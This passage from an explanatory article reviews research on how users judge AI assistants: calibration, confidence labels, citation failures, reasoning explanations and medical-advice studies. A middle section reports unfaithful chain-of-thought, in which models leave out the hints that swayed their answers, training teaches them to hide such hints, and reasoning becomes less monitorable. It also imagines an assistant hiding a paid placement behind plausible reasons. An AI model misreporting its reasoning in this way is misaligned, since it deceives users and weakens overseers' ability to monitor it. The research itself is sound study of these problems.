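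These assistants differ in discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The assistant that always says 80% has an AUC of 0.5, and the other has an AUC of about 0.73.

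### How well current models judge themselves

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. Some questions were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that guessed among the four options and always said 25% would score 0.1875.

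Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as one of the two best, so users can infer little about calibration from a brand name. The paper's conclusion that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated is weakly supported, because the two best models tie to three decimal places and the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

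Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a short quiz on reading charts and tables. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of about 98% and was right 84% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated the same confidence but was right 97% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was just as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but stated only 89% confidence. In a harder test, models had to find answers in a folder of invented financial documents. Their accuracy with the full folder ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%, and Sánchez reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The document test had only 41 questions, and an audit of its automatic grader found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the grader worked.

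The most extreme case comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. For the 87 that turned out to be clear and still open, it gave an average chance of 62% but solved nine, or about 10%. Still, it tended to give somewhat higher chances to the problems it solved than to those it didn't (AUC 0.71). It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

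Few users ask an assistant to settle open conjectures, and estimating whether a long project will succeed is harder than judging a finished answer. But the result shows that a model's confidence can be badly wrong as a probability and still help a user decide what to check first. High confidence is a reason to check an answer after the others, but rarely a reason to skip the check when an error would be serious.

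### What readers infer from the wording

Most answers come without a percentage, so users have to infer the assistant's confidence from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared those inferences with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer before it writes any explanation. They used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) and published the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

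Participants read a question and the model's answer with its usual explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with only about 0.6 for participants' estimates. The explanations therefore left out information about which answers were doubtful.

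In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations. The long explanations ran to between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest. A model can write a detailed explanation for any answer, so a user who takes detail as a sign of knowledge can be misled.

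Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers' estimates for these responses were more accurate and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But when participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, matched wording did not make them more accurate. Most had no specialist knowledge, and a person can learn that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. Matched wording helps most when users can look the matter up, which these participants could not do.

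### An experiment with six displays

Each participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw one screenshot of a phone conversation. In it, an assistant answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was right or wrong, and the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times the right one. The screenshot used one of six displays.

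| Display | What accompanied the answer |
|---|---|
| Text label | "High" or "low" confidence, with a "Learn more" link |
| Bubble | The same information in a separate, more prominent chat bubble |
| Percentage | 85% or 30% confidence |
| Sources | Icons for sources |
| Sources and wording | Source icons, with a sentence in the answer claiming wide agreement or advising the user to double-check |
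| None | Nothing |

After at least 30 seconds, participants used five-point scales to rate the answer's accuracy, whether they had enough information to judge it, how much they would trust the assistant, and their overall impression. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right and asked them to rate their trust and overall impression again.

Before participants learned the truth, the type of display accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. People trusted the assistant slightly more with a text label (by 0.13 standard deviations) or source icons (by 0.16) than with a percentage. No display reliably changed trust compared with having none. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, yet people in the experiment trusted the assistant least with percentages. A display should make trust more accurate, and lower trust may be more accurate,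 so this result doesn't count against percentages.

The confidence level displayed with an answer also had a small effect on ratings. Participants gave answers marked as high confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those marked as low confidence. The same participants gave right answers an average of 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Displaying high confidence therefore raised ratings about as much as being correct did, and the researchers found no sign that it did so less for wrong answers. They had put high and low confidence on right and wrong answers alike, so the displays influenced ratings even though they carried no information about accuracy. The experiment can't show whether accurate displays would help people.

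Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a detectable effect on trust or overall impression. Correctness accounted for nearly half the variation in trust, and participants trusted the assistant 1.9 standard deviations more if it had been right. People should respond this way, because a confidence label is an estimate of whether an answer is right and adds nothing once the user knows. In ordinary use, though, users aren't told soon afterwards whether the answer was right, so they are left with the judgement they made beforehand.

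Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 points after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues report especially sharp drops when a confident answer proved wrong, and they suggest that developers should prefer cautious labels. But the larger fall may partly reflect a higher starting level of trust, and labeling every answer low confidence would be no more informative than labeling every answer high confidence.

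Participants were more sceptical of the medical answers whichever display they saw. Confidence indicators also seemed to affect participants less on those answers, although survey respondents had said such information mattered most for health. All these effects might be larger in real use, because participants judged a single static image, had no decision to make and could not open the sources.

### Three questions about a source

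A link should let the user check an answer against a source other than the assistant. It can do that only if the page exists, supports the claim and is reliable. An assistant with web search finds pages, writes an answer and attaches links, but those links can fail any of these conditions.

**Does the page exist?** *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) automatically tested links from ten AI systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. For 3% to 13% of the links, the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy from any date, so the researchers concluded that the pages had probably never existed. This group would also include any real pages that the archive missed.

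Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in "deep research" mode, which writes long reports, gave an average of 113 links per question but had the highest rate of apparently invented ones, so more links did not mean more reliable ones. In a separate test on questions from 32 academic and professional fields, 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on health and medicine failed, compared with 4% in mathematics. These models date from 2025 or earlier. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links before they answered, the share of broken links fell below 1%. Developers can therefore fix this problem without any effort from the user.

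**Does the page support the claim?** The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, significant sourcing problems in 31% and significant accuracy problems in 20%.

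Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall from 31% to about 18%. These figures also count answers with no source at all, so they don't measure how often links failed to support claims. However, every assistant gave some links that failed in this way. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau had described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the page it cited contained no such description. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting the claim.

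The broadcasters are not neutral, because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, and their own journalists rated the answers. The prompts also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which most users would not do. The answers date from May and June 2025, and assistants had already been improving. The share of answers with significant problems of any kind fell from 51% in the BBC's first round of tests to 37% in its part of this one.

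*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the cited pages support many of the claims in assistants' answers, but that a "non-trivial fraction" rest on pages the assistant found and did not cite, or on no page it found. Claims without a page may come from the model's training. They can still be true, but the user has no source to check them against.

A linked page can be real and contain the claim but still be a bad source. In the EBU test, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as fact when asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. When asked how long Putin had been president, it answered from two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy page, which left out the constitutional changes that had kept him in power. It also relied partly on Nvidia's own website to explain what Nvidia is famous for.

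This is an easier form of Goldman's problem of the novice and the expert. A user may have no idea how reliable an assistant is about blood pressure drugs, yet have good reason to trust a national health service. A link to a publisher she knows can let her rely on that publisher instead of the assistant, provided the publisher really published the claim.

### Who opens the links

In a 2026 UK survey by the Association of Online Publishers, only 26% of users said they clicked the links in a chatbot's answer to verify it, compared with 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for search results without AI (Brussels Times, citing Press Gazette). The association has an interest in a low figure, because publishers lose visits when people read only the assistant's answer. The figures are also self-reported. They are compatible with Warren and colleagues' survey, in which 95% said they checked answers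 at least some of the time, because someone who checks occasionally may leave most links unopened.

The same publishers' survey found that 90% of people believe a chatbot's answer if they recognise its source as trustworthy, compared with 10% if they recognise it as untrustworthy. About a third go no further than the answer when they trust the source highly. They are relying on a name that the assistant has printed. In the Tagesschau example, the assistant named a respected source for a claim that the source did not contain.

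A small warning seems to do little to make people check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), an article from Penn State University's news service, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. (Sundar wrote the 2022 paper on trustworthiness cues with a different Liao.) The 477 participants believed they were testing a new health assistant. Each chose a question from a list, and the assistant gave a false answer, in a more conversational style for some participants than for others. One false claim was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

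The researchers also varied what came with the answer: nothing, a small icon warning of possible errors, an optional button for checking the evidence, or a button that participants had to click to continue. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. When the button was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked it.

People who choose to check may already be more suspicious, which could explain part of the difference. The experiment also used only false answers, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked equally successful. A test would need to include true answers as well to show that checking makes trust more accurate.

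### When a link becomes evidence

An assistant can attach a link to a false claim as easily as to a true one. Suppose a user thinks a claim is 80% likely to be right, and the assistant links every claim it makes. The link alone should leave her estimate at 80%, even if it names a respected source. Suppose also, with invented figures, that the linked pages support 80% of the assistant's true claims and 10% of its false ones. If she opens the page and it supports the claim, her estimate should rise to about 97%, as the odds go from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1. If the page doesn't support the claim, her estimate should fall to about 47%.

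How much a source link should raise a user's confidence in a claim depends on the publisher. If the assistant draws on sites that publish claims without checking them, pages on those sites might support 40% of the assistant's false claims. A supporting page would then raise the user's confidence to only about 89%.

A link could count as evidence before the user opens it if the developer had checked whether each linked page supports its claim, and outsiders had measured how often those checks were right. Checking only that the page exists isn't enough, because a real page may not support the claim. Until such checks exist, users need to open a link and find the supporting passage to get evidence from it. This takes time, so they should start with the claim their decision depends on. Developers could make checking faster by quoting the relevant passage beside the claim, as some interviewees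 asked.

Source links can mislead a user even when each page supports the claim it is cited for, because the assistant chooses which pages to cite. For example, every sentence in an answer about a blood pressure drug may match its source while the answer leaves out a study that found a serious side effect. The user has to do her own search to find that study.

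## Stated reasons and second opinions

A linked page can confirm a sentence in an answer, but it doesn't show why the assistant gave that answer. Many assistants now offer reasons as well. Their models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users only a summary of these steps.

Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel, saying it is near the station and has good reviews. Both claims may be true and make a good argument for the hotel, yet the assistant may have picked it because the hotel paid for the placement. A user who knows the subject can judge whether the argument is sound by reading it, but reading it doesn't settle whether the argument produced the recommendation. That is a question about the assistant, and it bears on the assistant's alignment and on what it will recommend next time.

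### Whether reasons help people spot wrong answers

In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to flawed reasons. Each of their 68 participants put six factual questions to a mock assistant, which gave a yes-or-no answer and a short rationale. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate mistake. When asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, the assistant correctly answered no, but the flawed rationale placed Miami in California before concluding that it isn't on the West Coast. Some rationales also ended with a sentence expressing certainty or hesitation.

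Participants accepted 94% of the answers that had a correct rationale and 86% of those that had a flawed one. They accepted 96% when the rationale ended with a confident sentence, 84% when it ended with a hesitant one, and 91% when it had neither. A sentence that contained no information about the subject therefore affected acceptance about as much as a factual mistake did. It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared immediately, after a delay or when participants pressed a button.

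Several participants said they had checked the steps, and one said a single wrong step would make them distrust an answer. The researchers varied the rationale but not the answer, so participants who accepted the Miami answer were right to do so whichever rationale they saw. The 86% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants failed to check. The experiment shows that people partly notice bad reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasons help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The paper also claims that flawed rationales reduced trust more than showing none, but the experiment had no group without rationales.

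Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied questions that have no right answer. Their 121 participants, from the United States and Britain, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for a work presentation. The table shows the replies for someone who values caring for others above achievement, and how often participants chose each type of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

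| What the adviser shares with the user | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants preferred the adviser that used their own values to argue for the option those values seemed to oppose. This preference faded when they considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, and no adviser was reliably preferred. Participants were also less willing to use any adviser as its role grew. They turned down all three advisers in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about letting one draft a message, and 38% about letting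 one act for them.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may want alternatives grounded in what they care about. But the researchers inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire rather than asking, so some people may have picked the "opposing" adviser because they agreed with it. All the choices were also hypothetical.

For justified trust, how the researchers made the replies matters more than which ones people liked. They had GPT-5.5 argue for each of two options from each of two values, and human readers could usually identify which option and value a reply was meant to represent. An assistant can therefore use a person's own values to argue for either side of her dilemma. Hearing her values in its reasons is weak evidence that it is aligned with her, because an assistant steering her for someone else's benefit could give the same reasons.

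Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people judge its answers. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates, including a group that saw no reasons, and showed each participant eight hard science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI's answer was wrong on half of the problems, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

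| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Participants who read the full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, which doesn't fit well with Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning traces are persuasive but not informative. That description better fits the argument for the answer, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the largest gain in overall accuracy, from 54% to 60%, could be due to chance. Participants who read the full trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

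Arguments for and against an answer did as well as the full trace and led people to accept the fewest wrong answers. Users can ask an assistant for arguments on both sides, but this small experiment is weak evidence that doing so will help them.

People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch among 50 participants, who preferred reasoning that began with a plan or divided the problem into parts but were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step reasoning.

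Some errors are much harder to spot than others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants each read an AI's reasoning about one moral scenario and said whether it contained an error. They reported errors in 69% of the arguments that contradicted themselves, 66% of those that invented details, and only 39% of those that left out an important step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound arguments. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors, while their trust stayed about the same.

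Trust in the system closely followed agreement with its verdict (a correlation of 0.82). The researchers take this as a sign that people trust the AI because they like its conclusion. But a good argument can also lead people to agree, and we can't tell from a correlation which explanation is right.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Researchers usually test this by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure." If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it. If the model then argues in its reasoning for B from the facts of the question and never mentions the hint, it has left out something that helped produce the answer. Since models sometimes change their answers by chance, careful researchers also measure how often they switch to B without a hint.

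Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-cue test in 2023. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), they found that irrelevant cues, such as the order of multiple-choice options, could change a model's answer, while its explanation gave logical-sounding reasons and omitted the cue. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models that write a reasoning trace before answering. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that these models also rarely mentioned the hints that influenced them.

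The problem also arises without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model leaned towards "yes" and found reasons afterwards.

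Newer results are more mixed. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports tests of eleven models with encoded hints, such as an arithmetic expression. A model that has to write out the steps to decode such a hint will reveal in its reasoning that it used the hint. The models also tended to write out the steps when they could have decoded the hint silently. The paper's tentative explanation is that later stages of training entrench the habit. Nobody had told these models to hide anything, so the result doesn't show what a model would do if it had a reason to hide something.

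Training can also teach a model to leave the hint out. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. The model learned to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training method made it mention them much more often. How openly a model reasons therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less monitorable, meaning that it was less useful to an observer trying to detect what the model was doing.

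Some researchers study a model's internal activity instead of what it writes. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used this activity to predict whether a model would use a hint. Their predictions from before the model had written any of its reasoning were as good as those of an AI monitor that read all of it. Ordinary users have no access to this kind of evidence.

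*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper that criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might make a model look again at option B, and the steps it then writes might really lead it to that answer. Failing to mention the hint therefore makes an account incomplete but not necessarily false. For the hotel recommendation, an incomplete account is still a problem because it leaves out the payment, which the user needs to know about.

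Users are in a worse position than the researchers, since they often see only a summary of the reasoning and don't know which influences to look for. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants rated how well each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the full reasoning traces helpful 57% of the time, and the arguments for the answer, which a different model had written afterwards, helpful 83% of the time. People can thus feel they understand how an AI reached its answer even when the explanation doesn't describe the actual process.

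A user can learn more about why an assistant recommended something by changing the question than by reading its stated reasons. For example, she can ask which of two hotels is better, then ask again in a new conversation with their order reversed. If the recommendation changes with the order, the reasons the assistant first gave did not determine it. If the recommendation stays the same, the order probably isn't the cause, but another hidden influence, such as a payment, could still be affecting it.

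### Whom an explanation gives reason to trust

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) argues that explanations don't justify a user's trust in an AI, but can help justify the public's trust in someone who uses one. The paper defines trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. An explanation would therefore support a doctor's trust in a diagnostic system only if it gave her good reason to believe the system is reliable, and that belief led her to monitor it less.

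They think explanations do neither. A doctor can learn how reliable a system is without an explanation, by comparing its diagnoses with the correct ones, and explaining a diagnosis doesn't make the system more accurate. An explanation can help her examine a suspicious result, but then she is monitoring the system, which on this definition is the opposite of trusting it.

The patient, however, trusts the doctor and the system together. Ferrario and Loi imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He hesitates to overrule it because it is more accurate on average than doctors with his level of experience. An explanation then highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the AI's result, and they lie far from the lesion, which gives him good reason to follow his own judgement. If explanations help doctors catch errors in this way, they make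 the pair more reliable. Patients then have more reason to trust AI in medicine, partly because doctors do not fully trust it and are willing to overrule it.

One objection is that a patient might trust an AI more after learning that its developers used explanations to find and fix its faults. Ferrario and Loi answer that tests of the finished system show how reliable it is, regardless of how the developers improved it. They accept explainability as a substitute for such tests only when judging a doctor and an AI working together, because data on how well such pairs perform are scarce and unlikely to reach patients.

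The argument about users depends heavily on defining trust as the absence of monitoring, but its main point holds under other definitions. If a user checks every step of a proof and finds it valid, she can accept the conclusion without trusting whoever wrote it. Similarly, a good explanation can justify relying on one answer without settling how far to trust the assistant on the next.

The argument about the public depends on whether explanations make pairs more reliable, and Ferrario and Loi say this needs testing. Palod and colleagues' results are weak evidence that they do, though the participants were not experts. The dermatologist has two advantages over most users of AI assistants. He knows enough to see that the highlighted area is irrelevant, and the highlighting comes from an analysis of what influenced the system. An assistant's stated reasons are more text from the same model,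 and the hint tests show that they can leave out what influenced it.

The patient also can't assume that a doctor who has an explainable system examines its explanations. The patient would learn more from knowing how often the doctor overrules the AI and how often he is right to do so.

### When a second assistant agrees

A user who can't judge an assistant's stated reasons may ask another assistant. Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the second is wrong on 10% of the questions the first gets wrong, so both are wrong on 1% of all questions. If they always fail on the same questions, both are wrong on 10%, and the second opinion adds nothing.

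Let e be the error rate of each model and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. Then

P(both wrong) = e² + ρe(1 − e)

With e at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Models agree | Agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 98.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 85.6% | 96.7% |
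| 0.5 | 5.5% | 91% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 90% |

As the correlation between the models' errors rises, the models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The second model also catches fewer of the first model's mistakes, disagreeing with 90% of its wrong answers if the errors are independent but only 45% at a correlation of 0.5. Magnus's view that asking several chatbots helps little therefore holds only if their errors are strongly correlated.

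Errors can be correlated even if the two models have nothing in common, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models answer the same four-fifths of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and guess on the rest. Each is wrong on 10% of the questions, but both are wrong on 5%, five times as many as if their errors were independent. When they agree on a hard question, their answer has only a 50% chance of being right. Shared training data, or web searches that lead to the same mistaken page, can raise the correlation further.

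High agreement between two models doesn't show that their errors are independent. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 identify the conflicting values in 200 candidate dilemmas, and the models agreed on the broad type of conflict in 172. Without a separate record of the right answers, nobody can tell how many of those 172 were shared mistakes. To measure how correlated the models' errors are, researchers have to give both models questions with known answers and count how often both get the same question wrong.

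There is some evidence that people and AI models miss similar kinds of errors. *Critical or Compliant?* also tested AI models on the errors planted for its human participants. The models were good at spotting contradictions and invented details but, like the participants, much worse at spotting missing steps. If a user misses a gap in one assistant's argument, another assistant may well miss it too.

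How a user asks for a second opinion can also affect the answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from models of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. AI-written arguments for or against an answer shifted both sets of ratings, and the models were more sensitive to them than people were. If a user pastes one assistant's argument into another and asks whether it is right, the second may therefore agree because the argument swayed it. The user should ask the second assistant the original question without including the first one's answer.

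If two assistants disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to check further. If they agree, they may still both be wrong, and a third assistant may repeat their mistake. When the stakes are high, a pharmacist or the tax office's guidance is a better check, provided it does not rely on the same faulty source.

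## Test scores and medical advice

A user who can't judge an assistant's answers may look at its test scores. Developers usually release a model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and models can now pass medical licensing exams. These scores are evidence that a model can answer exam questions. Someone with a pain in her side has a different task. She has to describe the pain, understand the reply and decide whether to see a doctor.

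### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested how well people do this with a language model's help. The researchers ran the Oxford-led experiment in autumn 2024 and released a preprint in April 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026.

The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, read scenarios and imagined that the symptoms were their own. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose one of five courses of action and named the conditions they had considered.

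The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

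| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 48% at most | About 43% |

The first control figure follows from the paper's finding that the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The second is the average for all four groups, which did not differ reliably in their choice of action. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

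On the study's website, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The results support this for naming conditions, but show no reliable difference in deciding what to do. The comparison also depends on what people would use instead. In a country without a free and reliable site like the NHS's, a control group might do worse.

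### Where the right answers got lost

When the models had a scenario's full text, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants then included one in less than 34.5% of their final answers.

On average, then, the models named a relevant condition over a quarter less often when they had to rely on what participants told them, and participants left about half of those relevant suggestions out of their final answers. If a new model were perfect when tested alone but had the same proportional losses, its users would name a relevant condition only about 36% of the time. If participants had kept every relevant suggestion from the existing models, they would have named a relevant condition about 69% of the time, far more often than the control group.

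To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

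The models made mistakes too. Two began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. Another recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in their scenario were caused by bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The first participant had no way of knowing that this was medically important, but GPT-4o could have asked how the headache began.

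Participants also had trouble choosing between suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the list, so participants did little better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions. One person explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

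The scoring may exaggerate part of the gap. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model answering alone may have named more. But this can't explain the gap in choosing a course of action, where each answer was a single option and GPT-4o alone still did much better than the people using it.

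Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. The researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their performance on a scenario was unrelated to people's performance on it. A model might pass such an exam whether or not it helps its users, so passing is weak evidence that it will help them.

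### Whether newer assistants have narrowed the gap

All three models are now old, and newer assistants may be better at asking for missing details. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SymptomAI* with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms. The researchers, who worked at Google, randomly assigned each of them to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, while the other four asked follow-up questions.

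For the 1,228 participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether the assistant's top five suggestions included it. They did 78% of the time for the two versions that used standard medical questions and 72% for the two that chose their own. The four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Doctors have long relied on such interviews. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 patients.

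Interviewing can therefore recover some of what users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list, not what people did after reading it, and Bean's participants lost at least as much at that stage. The accuracy figures also cover only people who had received a diagnosis, so they show little about those who stayed at home, rightly or wrongly. The user-led version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model by 2026.

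TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes a smaller study, reported in *The Lancet*, in which 98 patients talked to Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, before an urgent appointment at a clinic. The clinicians who watched the conversations never had to step in for safety, and the researchers flagged one invented statement. Every patient then saw a doctor, so the study doesn't show what the patients would have decided with only the chatbot's advice.

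People with medical training seem to benefit more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with their usual resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Training may help people describe a case and recognise a good suggestion.

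Tests of the newest models still tend to leave out ordinary users. For example, *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases. This kind of test can show that models have improved, but not that their users make better decisions.

### How the test shapes the score

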